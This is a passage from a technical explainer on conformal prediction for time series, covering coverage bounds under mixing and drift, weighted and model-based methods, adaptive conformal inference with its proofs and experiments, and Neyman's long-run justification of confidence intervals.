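Barber and Pananjady constructed a series to show how close the actual loss can come to the bound. Take any c between 0 and 1. With probability c/4, the series is a sawtooth with a very long period; otherwise its values are independent draws from the same range. This mixture is stationary, and β(τ) is at most c/2 at every gap, so the bound on the loss is at most c. But the sawtooth almost always rises above all its past values and causes a miss, so the actual loss is at least (1 − α)c/4, apart from a term that vanishes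 as the period grows. For a 90% target, this is 22.5% of c, so no general bound in terms of the same quantities can improve on this one by more than a factor of about 4.4.

The dependence in this example never fades, and the best choice of τ is zero. The example shows that the mixing term is necessary but does not test the τ/n term. The evidence for that term is the moving-average simulation, in which the loss appeared proportional to the order of the average divided by n.

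Dependence can also make the sets too wide. If no two scores are equal, the same counting argument shows that coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most τ/(n − L + 1) plus the average switch coefficient, apart from the rounding of the rank. In the example with n = 999, coverage lies between 89% and 91%.

These results assume a score function that comes from separate data. A forecaster normally trains the model on the first part of the series and calibrates on the rest. The earliest calibration points then directly follow the training data, so the model may fit them better than it will fit the new point. The proof deals with this by ignoring the first τ* calibration scores, although the method itself still uses them. If n₁ is the number of calibration points, the loss is at most

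(τ + ατ* + L)/(n₁ − τ* − L + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ*).

The bound rises only slightly. For the moving average of order 10 with 999 calibration points and no memory, it rises from 1 percentage point to 1.1. When β(τ) = 0.9^τ, it rises from 6 percentage points to about 7.3.

### A probability with an unknown error

Under stationarity and mixing, conformal prediction still guarantees a coverage probability close to 1 − α at every step, however bad the model is. This probability is still marginal, so it averages over calm and turbulent pasts. The guarantee also lacks the independence of misses that exchangeability provides. In the moving average of order 10, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 10/11. Even if the threshold is exactly right for 90% coverage, a miss is followed by another miss about two times in three, instead of one time in ten.

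A more basic difference is that exchangeability alone guarantees a definite coverage level, while mixing guarantees nothing for any particular n unless the forecaster also assumes how fast the series mixes. If the sawtooth is modified to jump to a random value with probability one in a million at each step, it becomes β-mixing, because β(τ) shrinks to zero at least as fast as 0.999999^τ. Yet the probability of a jump within 100 steps is only about one in ten thousand, so with n = 99 and α = 0.01 the prediction set still misses about 90% of the time.

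The mixing rate is rarely known. In *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026), Zhai, Cheng and Wu note that mixing coefficients can seldom be computed even from a known model, and that for some simple series they make the bounds uninformative. In *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011), McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish complained that researchers never test mixing assumptions, and proposed a way to estimate the coefficient β(τ) from a single series. Khaleghi and Lugosi could not verify some of that paper's main claims and constructed other estimators. These converge to the true coefficients if the series is stationary and the coefficients have a finite sum, but the theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

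Under stronger assumptions, the error in estimating the mixing coefficients shrinks at a known rate. *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (Grünewälder and Khaleghi, 2024) shows that for a Markov chain with finitely many states, the expected error in estimating a coefficient is of order log(n)/√n. With 10,000 observations this is about 9 percentage points before constants, but if β(τ) = 0.9^τ, the loss of coverage the forecaster wants to bound is less than one point.

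## What if the series does not mix, drifts, or cannot be checked?

Mixing can fail in a series that looks perfectly well behaved. Suppose each value is the average of the previous value and a fair coin flip, which counts as 0 or 1:

Y_t = (Y_{t−1} + coin flip)/2.

*Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) uses this recursion as a test case. If the first value is uniform between 0 and 1, so is every later value, and the series is stationary. The correlation between two values halves with each extra step between them, so at 20 steps it is about one in a million.

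In binary, each step shifts the digits of the old value one place to the right and puts the new flip in front, so old flips move to later digits but never disappear. If a forecaster always predicts 1/2 and uses the absolute error V_t as the score, each score determines the one before it, because V_{t−1} = |2V_t − 1/2|. Applying this formula repeatedly recovers every earlier score.

The scores therefore fail even strong mixing, also called α-mixing (this α is not the miss rate). The α-mixing coefficient is the largest difference between the joint probability of an earlier and a later event and the product of their separate probabilities. Today's score is at most 1/4 with probability 1/2, and any later score determines whether this happened. The same event can therefore serve as both the earlier and the later event, which gives a joint probability of 1/2 and a product of 1/4. The coefficient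 is thus 1/4 at every gap, the highest value it can have. The β-mixing coefficient is 1 at every gap, so the β-mixing bounds give no guarantee.

The failure depends on infinite precision. If the forecaster stored each value to ten binary digits, or about three decimal places, each stored value would depend only on the last ten flips. Stored values ten or more steps apart would be independent, and with 999 calibration points the β-mixing bound on the loss of coverage would be under one percentage point.

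### The effect of a single shock

Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem with a different measure of dependence. They treat each score as a function of all the independent random shocks up to that time, replace one shock with a fresh copy, and ask how much this changes the score k steps later. Let θ_k be the square root of the largest probability, over all thresholds, that the replacement moves that score across the threshold. θ_k is a version of the functional dependence measure, and Θ is its sum over all k.

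In the recursion, replacing one flip changes the value k steps later by at most 1/2^(k+1), so θ_k shrinks geometrically and Θ is at most about 4.4. For independent scores with a continuous distribution, Θ is about 0.7.

If Θ is finite, the scores have a continuous distribution and n is large enough, Zhai and colleagues prove that marginal coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

2/n + 3(Θ²/(4n))^(1/3).

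The proof starts with a fixed threshold. The share of calibration scores below it has variance at most Θ²/n, regardless of how the scores depend on each other. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the true coverage of the conformal threshold is off by more than u is of order Θ²/(nu²). The total error is at most about u plus this probability, and choosing u to minimize the sum gives a bound of order (Θ²/n)^(1/3).

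The bound is very loose. For the recursion with α = 0.1 and Θ = 4.4, the theorem applies only above about 39,000 calibration points, where the bound is still 15 percentage points. Reducing it to one percentage point takes about 130 million calibration points. Actual coverage is far better. Zhai and colleagues simulated a variant that squares each value and always forecasts 1/3. With a 90% target, coverage was 88.8% at n = 32 and 90.2% at n = 4,096. Exchangeable data would give 90.9% at n = 32.

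A second bound shrinks like 1/√n. It requires the scores to have a density that is not too small near the correct threshold, and the next score, given the past, to have a density that is not too large there. The recursion violates the second condition because the next score has only two possible values once the past is known.

Very long memory slows convergence further. When the errors are Gaussian and the effect of a shock fades like k^(−0.6) after k steps, Θ is infinite. A separate result by Zhai and colleagues still bounds the coverage error by a multiple of n^(−0.2), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data.

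Functional dependence is often easier to calculate than mixing because it follows directly from a model's equations. But forecasters who apply conformal prediction to a black box usually do so because they don't know those equations.

### Weighting recent scores

All these results assume stationarity. For series that drift, Barber and colleagues proposed weighting the calibration scores. The forecaster fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each score in advance, with higher weights for points that probably resemble the new one. The new point gets weight 1. The threshold is the smallest calibration score such that the scores up to and including it account for at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new point's. If all the calibration scores together account for less than that, the prediction set includes every outcome. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary split conformal prediction.

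A common choice is to give the score from j steps ago the weight ρ^j, for some ρ below 1. If ρ is too small, the prediction sets become useless. The new point always has more than a share 1 − ρ of the total weight, so with ρ = 0.9 the calibration scores together have less than 90% of it. With a 90% coverage target, every set is then infinite.

Let d_i be the total variation distance between the list of scores and the same list with the new score and the i-th score swapped. The loss of coverage is then at most

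(w₁d₁ + … + w_n d_n)/(1 + w₁ + … + w_n).

In any fixed list, the scores above the weighted threshold carry at most a share α of the weight. So if we pick a position at random in proportion to the weights, it holds one of these scores with probability at most α. A swap moves the new score into that position, and d_i limits how much the swap can change the probability.

The bound on the coverage loss holds for any process, and it is zero for exchangeable data, whatever fixed weights are used. For independent data, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the i-th point and the new one. Suppose this distance grows by at most 0.0001 per step into the past. With 999 equally weighted scores, the bound is about 10 percentage points. If the weights instead decay by a factor of ρ = 0.99 per step into the past, it is about 2 percentage points.

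Sudden changes are harder to handle. If the distribution changed k steps ago, the bound on the loss of coverage is ρ^k. For ρ = 0.99, this is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

Barber and colleagues tested the method with ρ = 0.99 and a 90% target, using full conformal prediction with least-squares regression. A third version also gave recent data more weight in the regression. The table shows average coverage, with average interval width in brackets.

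| Data | Ordinary method | Weighted scores | Weighted scores and weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, i.i.d. | 90.0% (3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Simulated, two sudden changes | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Australian electricity | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |

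Weighting the scores restored most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals. Weighting the regression as well made the intervals narrower than the ordinary method's on all three series that changed, because the model adapted to the changes.

### Why swapping is a poor test of dependence

The weighted bound handles drift much better than dependence. Barber and Pananjady point out that under strong short-term dependence, swapping the last point with an earlier one may substantially change the joint distribution, because each point is then next to values unlike its own.

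In the moving average of order 10, the difference between neighbouring errors has variance 2, while the difference between unrelated errors has variance 22. A swap replaces a difference between neighbours with one between unrelated errors. If the score is the error itself, this change alone makes the total variation distance at least 0.52 for nearly every position. With 999 equally weighted scores, the bound on the loss therefore exceeds 50 percentage points. The switch-coefficient bound is only one percentage point, because it is computed after deleting the observations next to the cut.

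Dependence does not always make the swap distance large. Barber and colleagues give the example of a linear regression whose features form a time series but whose noise is independent. With enough data, a swap barely affects the residuals, even though a swap in the data is easy to detect.

The forecaster must also choose the weights without knowing the distances d_i. Barber and colleagues argue that qualitative knowledge is usually enough. For example, someone who expects gradual drift can use geometric weights without knowing its exact rate. This is a reasonable way to choose a method, but it does not quantify the loss of coverage.

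### Methods that need an accurate model

Other methods try to learn the dependence from past errors. *Conformal prediction for time series* presents one called EnbPI (Ensemble Batch Prediction Intervals). It trains many models on random resamples of the data and scores each training point against the average forecast of the models not trained on it. During forecasting, new errors replace old ones in a sliding window.

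According to *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022), EnbPI assumes that each outcome is a fixed function of the features plus a stationary, strongly mixing error, and that the models approximate this function well. EnbPI does not refit the models, so they eventually stop describing a series whose dynamics change. According to *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), EnbPI gives up distribution-free validity in finite samples in exchange for an approximate, asymptotic guarantee.

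At any given time, EnbPI also uses the same interval width for every input, which Stocker and colleagues call a major limitation. SPCI, introduced in *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022), instead uses recent errors to predict the quantiles of the next one, so its intervals can widen after a run of large errors.

*Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (Lee, Xu and Xie, 2025) introduces a related method, KOWCPI. It compares the last w errors with every earlier stretch of w errors and gives most weight to the errors that followed the most similar stretches. If the errors are stationary and mix fast enough, and their conditional distribution is smooth, coverage given the current features converges to 1 − α. This is stronger than marginal coverage. It does not contradict the impossibility result for feature-conditional coverage, because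 the smoothness assumption excludes the distributions that cause the problem.

Convergence can be slow. With the theoretically best amount of smoothing, the main error term shrinks like n^(−2/(w+4)), where n is the amount of data and w is the number of errors in the window. For a window of ten errors, halving that term takes 128 times as much data.

The practical gains can still be large. Lee and colleagues tested KOWCPI and split conformal prediction on hourly solar radiation in Atlanta, with a coverage target of 90%. KOWCPI covered 90% of outcomes with an average width of 48.8, while split conformal prediction covered 89% with an average width of 142. But a version of KOWCPI with a simpler kernel estimator covered only 41%, so a poor estimate of the quantiles can reduce coverage, not just widen the sets as a poor model does in the original theory.

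This is the main loss for a user with a black-box model. Barber and Pananjady object that such a model may not be consistent (its forecasts may never converge to the best possible ones), and that its user would still like valid coverage. Lee and colleagues defend their mixing assumption by arguing that it applies to the errors, not the original series, and that the underlying noise may be stationary and mixing even if the series is not. But the observed errors match that noise only if the model is accurate. If the model misses a trend, for example, its errors will contain that trend.

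Lee and colleagues also call strong mixing a relatively weak condition that many time series models meet, including linear autoregressions under mild assumptions. The coin-flip recursion is also a linear autoregression, but it fails to mix because its shocks have only two possible values.

### Leaving out a window

Methods that reuse the training data for calibration have another problem, even when dependence ends after one or two steps. Jiang and colleagues found that the jackknife can undercover badly because its left-out points have neighbours on both sides, unlike the newest point. EnbPI also scores points with models that may have been trained on the observations on both sides. The resulting bias disappears if the models converge to the true function, but a black-box model need not converge.

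The repair by Jiang and colleagues works as follows.

1. Choose a window length τ at least as long as the dependence is likely to last.
2. For each past point, refit the model without that point and the τ points after it, and compute the score of the omitted point.
3. Fit the model to all the data, forecast the next outcome, and take the threshold from the scores in step 2.

We can see why this helps by placing the series on a circle, with τ unseen points between its end and its beginning. Each omitted point then has a gap of τ after it, just as the newest point does. If rotating the circle doesn't change the joint distribution of its points, all positions are equivalent.

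Jiang and colleagues tested this with five kinds of model on a 50-dimensional moving average of order 1, with 200 observations and τ = 5. The jackknife undercovered with several models, especially ridge regression, nearest neighbours and kernel regression. Leaving out a window kept coverage close to 90% with all five, and its prediction regions were smaller than those of split conformal prediction, which trained on only half the data. On solar power records from Alabama, the jackknife's coverage with nearest neighbours fell well below 90%, and leaving out a window brought it close to the target.

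The theory is much weaker than these results. It requires a stable model, and the bound depends on the square root of ν, the probability that deleting a random block of training points changes the newest score by more than a set tolerance. For the moving average with a two-nearest-neighbour model, 200 observations and τ = 5, the tolerance is zero, ν is at most 0.06, and the loss is at most

2√0.06 + 6/200 ≈ 0.52.

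The theorem therefore guarantees only 38% coverage. The forecaster must also choose τ, and Jiang and colleagues suggest basing the choice on domain knowledge, autocorrelations or validation data.

### What one series can reveal

A forecaster can test exchangeability by betting against it. If the data are exchangeable, the randomised conformal p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so a gambler who bets on each new p-value at fair odds cannot expect to make money, even knowing the past ones. A conformal test martingale is the capital of such a gambler, starting from 1 unit. Under exchangeability, the probability that this capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1/100, by Ville's inequality, so reaching 100 is strong evidence against exchangeability.

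Suppose the target is 90% and the gambler bets only after a miss. The capital is multiplied by 5 if the next set also misses and by 5/9 otherwise. The bet is fair under exchangeability, because the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1. In the moving average of order 10, about two misses in three are followed by another miss, so the capital grows by a factor of 2.4 per bet on (geometric) average. At that rate it passes 100 after five or six bets.

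Yet with 999 calibration points, split conformal prediction loses at most one percentage point of coverage on this series. The test detects patterns in the p-values but does not measure how much coverage they cost. It also cannot by itself distinguish dependence from drift, since a gambler who bets on small p-values can profit from either. Barber and colleagues note that earlier work with conformal methods found distribution drift in the Australian electricity data. If the gambler's capital never grows, the gambler may just have chosen the wrong strategy.

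Estimating a mixing rate is harder still, because the available estimators need further assumptions. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a series switches between a calm and a turbulent state with probability one in a billion at each step, and its values are independent within each state. A record of 10,000 values almost certainly comes from a single state, so no test on the record can reliably distinguish the series from an i.i.d. one. But β(τ) is close to 1/2 even for gaps of a million steps, because the state before the gap nearly always persists after it.

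The undetected dependence is harmless in this case because, with 999 calibration points, the chance of a switch anywhere in the data is about one in a million, and without a switch the scores are exchangeable. The β-mixing bound is useless here, but the switch coefficients are nearly zero.

No test of past data can rule out a change that has not happened yet. The website's traffic before its viral video has the same distribution whether or not the video is about to appear. Forecasters must therefore always assume that the series is stationary up to the next observation.

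### Is the result still distribution-free?

Critics of mixing conditions can argue that a guarantee should hardly be called "distribution-free" if it depends on a mixing rate that cannot be verified. The guarantee holds for every distribution that mixes at a given rate, but the forecaster has to supply that rate, and the guaranteed coverage changes with it. The same objection applies to bounds that depend on Θ.

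Defenders can reply that exchangeability is also an assumption that involves a data point nobody has seen. Tests can reject exchangeability but cannot confirm it.

The reply is correct, but exchangeability at least gives a definite coverage level that does not depend on an unknown rate. An analyst can also sometimes create exchangeability by design. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the electricity data, the ordinary method's coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.9%. An analyst who samples cases from a fixed population can randomise their order in this way, but someone forecasting tomorrow's price cannot choose which observation comes last.

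Weighted methods also need assumptions. Barber and Tibshirani conclude that when the distribution can shift arbitrarily and in unknown ways, we cannot rely on any of the extensions of conformal prediction based on deviations from exchangeability.

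## How can long-run coverage be guaranteed without any assumption?

A forecaster who assumes nothing about the data can still widen her next prediction set after a miss and narrow it slightly after a hit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a rule called adaptive conformal inference (ACI). They proved that its long-run coverage is 1 − α on every possible data sequence.

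Like split conformal prediction, ACI takes its threshold from past scores, but it replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working level α_t that changes every round. The threshold q_t is the 1 − α_t quantile of the past scores, so a lower level gives a wider set. Let err_t be 1 if the set at round t misses and 0 if it covers. The next level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is a positive step size that the forecaster chooses. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a hit raises the level by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0045. One miss cancels nine hits, so the level stays put on average only if one set in ten misses.

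The level can leave the range from 0 to 1, where quantiles are defined. ACI returns the set of all possible outcomes when the level is below 0 and the empty set when it is above 1.

### The proof

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates.

1. Suppose the level is below 0. The set then contains every outcome and cannot miss, so the level rises. The level can therefore fall only from a value of 0 or more, and each fall is smaller than γ, so it never drops below −γ. Above 1 the set is empty and certain to miss, so by the same reasoning the level never exceeds 1 + γ.
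2. Add the updates for rounds 1 to T. The intermediate levels cancel, which leaves α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses).
3. Rearrange this as: number of misses − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ. By step 1, the right-hand side stays within fixed limits however large T is.

Dividing by T shows that the realised miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(Tγ).

The argument tracks hits and misses in a single sequence and uses no probability model, so it holds whether or not the data are random. The bound holds even if the forecaster refits the model and changes the score every round, and even if an opponent sees each prediction set before choosing the outcome.

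The argument relies on the infinite and empty sets in step 1. Suppose that α = α_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.005, and forecast errors grow every round, so each score exceeds all earlier ones. The first 23 sets miss, which lowers the level to −0.0035. Seven infinite sets then bring it back to 0, where the threshold is the largest past score. The next set misses, nine infinite sets follow, and these ten rounds repeat forever. Long-run coverage is therefore exactly 90%, even though every finite set misses.

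Ruling out infinite sets removes the guarantee. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) tested a version of ACI that cuts every set off at the largest score so far, and noted that it has no validity guarantee. In the example with growing errors, its sets would never contain the true value.

*SPLICE* (2026), which presents a method for filling gaps in time series, makes this mistake when it restates the theorem for a version that keeps α_t between 0.001 and 0.999. Its proof sums the updates as in step 2, but part of an update is lost whenever it would take α_t past a limit, so the sum no longer gives the number of misses. If errors keep growing and the set at level 0.001 is finite, α_t can stay at 0.001 while every set misses.

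### How long is the long run?

With α = α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T) = 181/T. It is 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and falls to one point only after 18,100 rounds, about 72 years of trading days.

The bound is much tighter on covering too rarely than on covering too often. Step 3 limits the excess misses to (α_1 + γ)/γ = 21 over the whole sequence. The figure of 181 applies only to covering too often, and because coverage cannot exceed 100%, it adds no restriction until round 1,810.

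| Rounds | Bound in either direction, percentage points | Largest possible shortfall in coverage, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 252 (one trading year) | 72 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 2,100 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| 18,100 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A forecaster who worries only about too many misses therefore waits about eight years for a guarantee of 89% coverage.

Gibbs and Candès argue that their bound is nearly tight in the worst case. They assume that one fixed level α* would give exactly the right coverage, and that the miss probability rises linearly with the level on each side of α*. They also replace each err_t with its expected value, so that the level moves smoothly towards α*. The average miss rate over T rounds then differs from α by about |α_1 − α*|/(Tγ) for large T. This is nearly the same as the bound, which has max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ in place of |α_1 − α*|. Since α* could be anywhere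 between 0 and 1, no general bound can do much better without further assumptions.

A reasonable starting level leads to far fewer excess misses than the worst case. If α* = 0.05, meaning the forecaster needs the 95% quantile of past scores to cover 90% of outcomes, the same calculation gives about ten excess misses in total. The miss rate starts at 14.7%, and its distance from 10% halves about every 146 rounds.

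A larger step of γ = 0.05 lowers the bound from 181/T to 19/T, but three misses in a row then take the level from 0.1 to below 0 and produce an infinite set. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it follow the shifts in their data.

### Stocks and election results

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock-market volatility, measured as the squared daily return. They forecast it with a GARCH model refitted every day to the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. The score was the absolute forecast error divided by the forecast, and they computed the threshold from the last 1,250 scores. The comparison method kept the level fixed at 0.1.

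The comparison used local coverage, the share of outcomes covered in a moving window of 500 trading days, or about two years. The fixed method's local coverage strayed far from 90%, for example on the shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's local coverage stayed within the range expected if each prediction set missed independently with probability 0.1.

Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks, but their main plots show only four, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. The plots therefore exaggerate how often a fixed level fails. They exaggerate ACI's performance less, since an appendix shows that ACI performed well on all 12.

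Part of ACI's success here follows from arithmetic. The sum in step 2 applies to any stretch of rounds. If the level is 0.1 at the start of a 500-day window, that window can contain at most 21 excess misses, so its coverage is at least 85.8%, whatever the market does.

ACI's local coverage also depended on the choice of score. It varied much more when Gibbs and Candès used the absolute error without dividing by the forecast, because those scores are much larger in turbulent periods. A larger step size partly fixed this.

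In a second experiment, they predicted Joe Biden's 2020 votes in about 3,000 US counties. To imitate election night, they ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, and randomly within each zone. The fixed method's coverage over the most recent 300 counties dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while ACI's stayed near 90%.

### Coverage at a single step

To bound the miss probability in a given round, Gibbs and Candès return to a probability model, the hidden Markov model. An unobserved state, such as a calm or turbulent market, follows a Markov chain, and the data are independent given the states. They also assume that the score and quantile function are fixed, and that the algorithm has run long enough for the level and the state to settle into a joint stationary distribution.

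Each state has an ideal level, at which the miss probability is exactly α. Let δ be the average absolute change in the ideal level from one round to the next, and let L limit how fast the miss probability changes with the level. The mean squared gap between the miss probability at a given round and α is then at most

L(1 + γ)δ/γ + Lγ/2.

A larger step size γ reduces the first term by following the ideal level more closely, but it also reacts more to chance hits and misses, which increases the second term. The best step size is √(2δ), which is larger when the distribution shifts faster.

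The theorem implies that coverage is close to the target at most steps, but only if the shifts are very small. A step of 0.005 is the best choice when δ = 0.0000125, and with L = 2 the bound then allows a typical (root-mean-square) gap of 10 percentage points. In the easiest case, the ideal level never changes and the miss probability equals the level. With the same step, the bound then allows a typical gap of 5 points, but a direct calculation gives about 1.5, so the bound is probably quite loose.

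### Updating the threshold directly

Instead of adjusting a level and looking up a quantile, a forecaster can adjust the threshold itself:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani call this quantile tracking, and Gui and colleagues treat it as a form of ACI. If all scores lie between 0 and B, a threshold of B or more covers every outcome and a negative threshold covers none. The threshold therefore stays within η of the range from 0 to B, and by the same summing argument, the realised miss rate differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT).

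The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes the proof as a pair of walls that confine the threshold. If q_1 = 0, the gap between the miss rate and α after T rounds is exactly q_{T+1}/(ηT). If the threshold exceeds B, the next set must cover, which lowers the threshold, and if the threshold is negative, the next set must miss, which raises it.

For example, suppose prices and forecasts lie between 0 and 200 dollars, so that B = 200, and the threshold starts at 18 dollars with η = 2 dollars. A miss raises the threshold by 1.80 dollars and a hit lowers it by 0.20. Over the whole sequence, there can be up to 91 excess misses, because the threshold has to climb to 200 dollars in small steps, but a shortfall of at most nine. ACI has the opposite imbalance, because a short run of misses lowers its level from 0.1 to 0, after which the sets are infinite.

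ACI is a special case of quantile tracking in which the score is the new error's rank among past errors, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 1 − α_t. Because ranks are bounded, ACI's guarantee holds even if the errors are unbounded. A forecaster who tracks the threshold directly needs bounded scores for the guarantee, but she can run the method without knowing the bound.

### Steps that shrink

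With a fixed step, the threshold never settles, since every round moves it by at least η times the smaller of α and 1 − α. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, let the step η_t shrink over time. They prove that the miss rate still differs from α by at most

(B + η_1)/(η_T T)

on every sequence, as long as the steps never increase.

The sum of err_t − α is no longer proportional to the change in the threshold, because the update multiplies each term by a step size η_t that can vary. But for any starting round r, the sum of η_t(err_t − α) from r to T equals q_{T+1} − q_r, which is at most B + η_1 in size. Multiplying each of these weighted sums by 1/η_r − 1/η_{r−1} (or by 1/η_1 for r = 1) and adding the results gives the unweighted sum. These coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1/η_T, so the unweighted sum is at most (B + η_1)/η_T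 in size.

If the data are i.i.d., the score function is fixed and the correct quantile is unique, the threshold also converges to that quantile under two conditions on the steps. Their sum must be infinite, so that the threshold can reach the quantile from any starting point, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that random hits and misses eventually stop moving it. If the scores have a continuous distribution, training-conditional coverage then converges to 1 − α. With a fixed step, this coverage instead keeps returning to values near 0 and near 1, because long runs of hits or misses eventually occur by chance.

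The result also holds for models that the forecaster retrains as data arrive, if their score functions converge. The textbook also mentions later work that drops the i.i.d. assumption when the model is asymptotically correct.

Steps proportional to t^{−(1−b)} meet both conditions for convergence if b is between 0 and 1/2, but their long-run bound is of order T^{−b}, so the guarantee for arbitrary data is weaker than with a fixed step. For example, if B = 1 and η_t = t^{−0.6} (b = 0.4), the bound is 2/T^{0.4}, or 5 percentage points after 10,000 rounds. The bound takes about 566,000 rounds to fall to one point, compared with 2,100 for a fixed step of 0.05.

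Angelopoulos and colleagues compared fixed and shrinking step sizes on Australian electricity demand, with a 90% target. They used every second observation as the series and the rest to estimate coverage at each moment. Both methods quickly reached 90% long-run coverage, and their plots of long-run coverage were indistinguishable. But coverage at each moment stayed close to 90% only with shrinking steps, and kept oscillating with the fixed step. They found the same on shuffled ImageNet images, which are exchangeable.

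Small steps make the threshold slow to adjust when the distribution suddenly changes. At round 10,000, the shrinking step is about 0.004, so raising the threshold by 0.2 takes at least 56 misses, compared with five for the fixed step. The forecaster can reset the step to a larger value when she suspects a change. By a more general version of the theorem, coverage still converges if resets are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too fast between them.

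### Control theory and late outcomes

Engineers use PID controllers to hold a quantity, such as the temperature of an oven, at a set value. These controllers react to the current error (P), the accumulated error (I) and the predicted trend (D). Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani adjust the threshold in the same way to control the miss rate, with quantile tracking as the P part.

The I part sets the threshold from the running total of err_t − α. When the total exceeds a limit, the rule raises the threshold enough that the next set must cover the outcome, and a large negative total forces a miss. The limit may grow with time, but more slowly than T. Long-run coverage then holds even for unbounded scores, although the sets that are forced to cover must again be infinite in that case.

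The D part is a second model, a "scorecaster", which predicts the next threshold from past data. It can learn, for example, that the main model makes larger errors every evening. The guarantee holds for any scorecaster if its predictions and the scores are bounded, because subtracting the scorecaster's prediction from both the score and the threshold doesn't change which outcomes are covered.

A scorecaster can help a lot if the errors follow a pattern. When predicting COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead with an 80% target, the official US ensemble forecast missed in eight out of ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21, while the PID method missed in three. Its scorecaster used data from all 50 states, most of which had their winter wave at about the same time. Over the whole period, the PID method's sets were also 37% wider on average than the ensemble's and covered 86% of outcomes,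 compared with 82%, so some of the improvement came from extra width.

With a Transformer forecasting electricity demand, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the PID method and ACI both covered about 90% of outcomes. The PID sets averaged 0.17 in width, while at least a tenth of the ACI sets were infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect gains this large only when the main model is imperfect, as it was here. If its errors have no pattern left, a complex scorecaster only adds noise and can make the sets larger.

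When forecasting four weeks ahead, the forecaster must wait four weeks to learn whether a set covered the outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) runs several copies of ACI in rotation, so that each copy's last result is available before its next turn. The summing argument applies to each copy separately, and the limits add up, so with five copies the bound of 181/T becomes 905/T.

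A single threshold that reacts to late results weakens the guarantee much less. Wang and Hyndman (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, prove this for forecasts h steps ahead, with scores between −B and B. The number of misses can differ from its target by at most B/η + h, instead of B/η + 1 for one-step forecasts, because up to h results may not have arrived yet when the threshold passes B. Their method also includes a scorecaster for such forecasts. The errors of the best possible h-step forecasts are approximately a moving average of order h − 1, so recent errors help to predict the next one.

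## What is the case for accepting long-run coverage as validity?

Statisticians justified interval estimates by their rate of success long before conformal prediction existed. Jerzy Neyman introduced the confidence interval in the 1930s as a way to estimate an unknown constant, such as the average income of Londoners in 1935, from a random sample. Before the statistician draws the sample, a 99% interval has a 99% probability of containing the constant, whatever the constant's value. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), Neyman defended the method on the grounds that a statistician who always uses it will be right in about 99% of cases.

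The cases need not be similar. One may concern incomes and the next radioactive decay. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, extended the reasoning to hypothesis tests across "human experience", from astronomy to highway traffic. If half of all tests of true hypotheses have a 1% risk of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis and the other half have a 5% risk, about 3% of all these tests will wrongly reject it. He criticized colleagues who thought such rates meaningful only when one tests the same hypothesis repeatedly.

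This suits time series, where no round repeats an earlier one. A defender of ACI can argue that it gives Neyman's statistician the same long-run coverage under weaker assumptions. Neyman's 99% holds only if the observations follow the assumed probability law, as he noted, whereas ACI reaches its target rate on every sequence.

But each of Neyman's intervals has a 99% probability of being right, and his long-run rate follows from this by the law of large numbers. In any large group of cases chosen before sampling, about 99% of the intervals will therefore also be right. ACI controls only the coverage rate over the whole sequence. In the earlier example with steadily growing errors, it settles into returning nine infinite sets for every finite one, and every finite set misses.

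### Today's interval

The single-case problem is whether a forecaster whose intervals are right 90% of the time in the long run should be 90% confident in today's interval. Neyman refused to assign a probability to a particular interval. If the computed limits are 1 and 3 and the true value is 5, putting these numbers into the formula for a 95% interval gives a 95% probability that 5 lies between 1 and 3, which is absurd. He also quoted the mathematician Richard von Mises as saying that probability theory has nothing to do with how likely Germany is to go to war with Liberia again. Neyman saw confidence intervals as a guide to behaviour over many cases.

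Not everyone in this tradition accepts this restriction. Birnbaum (1977) argued that standard practice treats the results of these procedures as evidence about the case at hand. *Distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015) calls the purely behavioural view attributed to Neyman "largely a fable".

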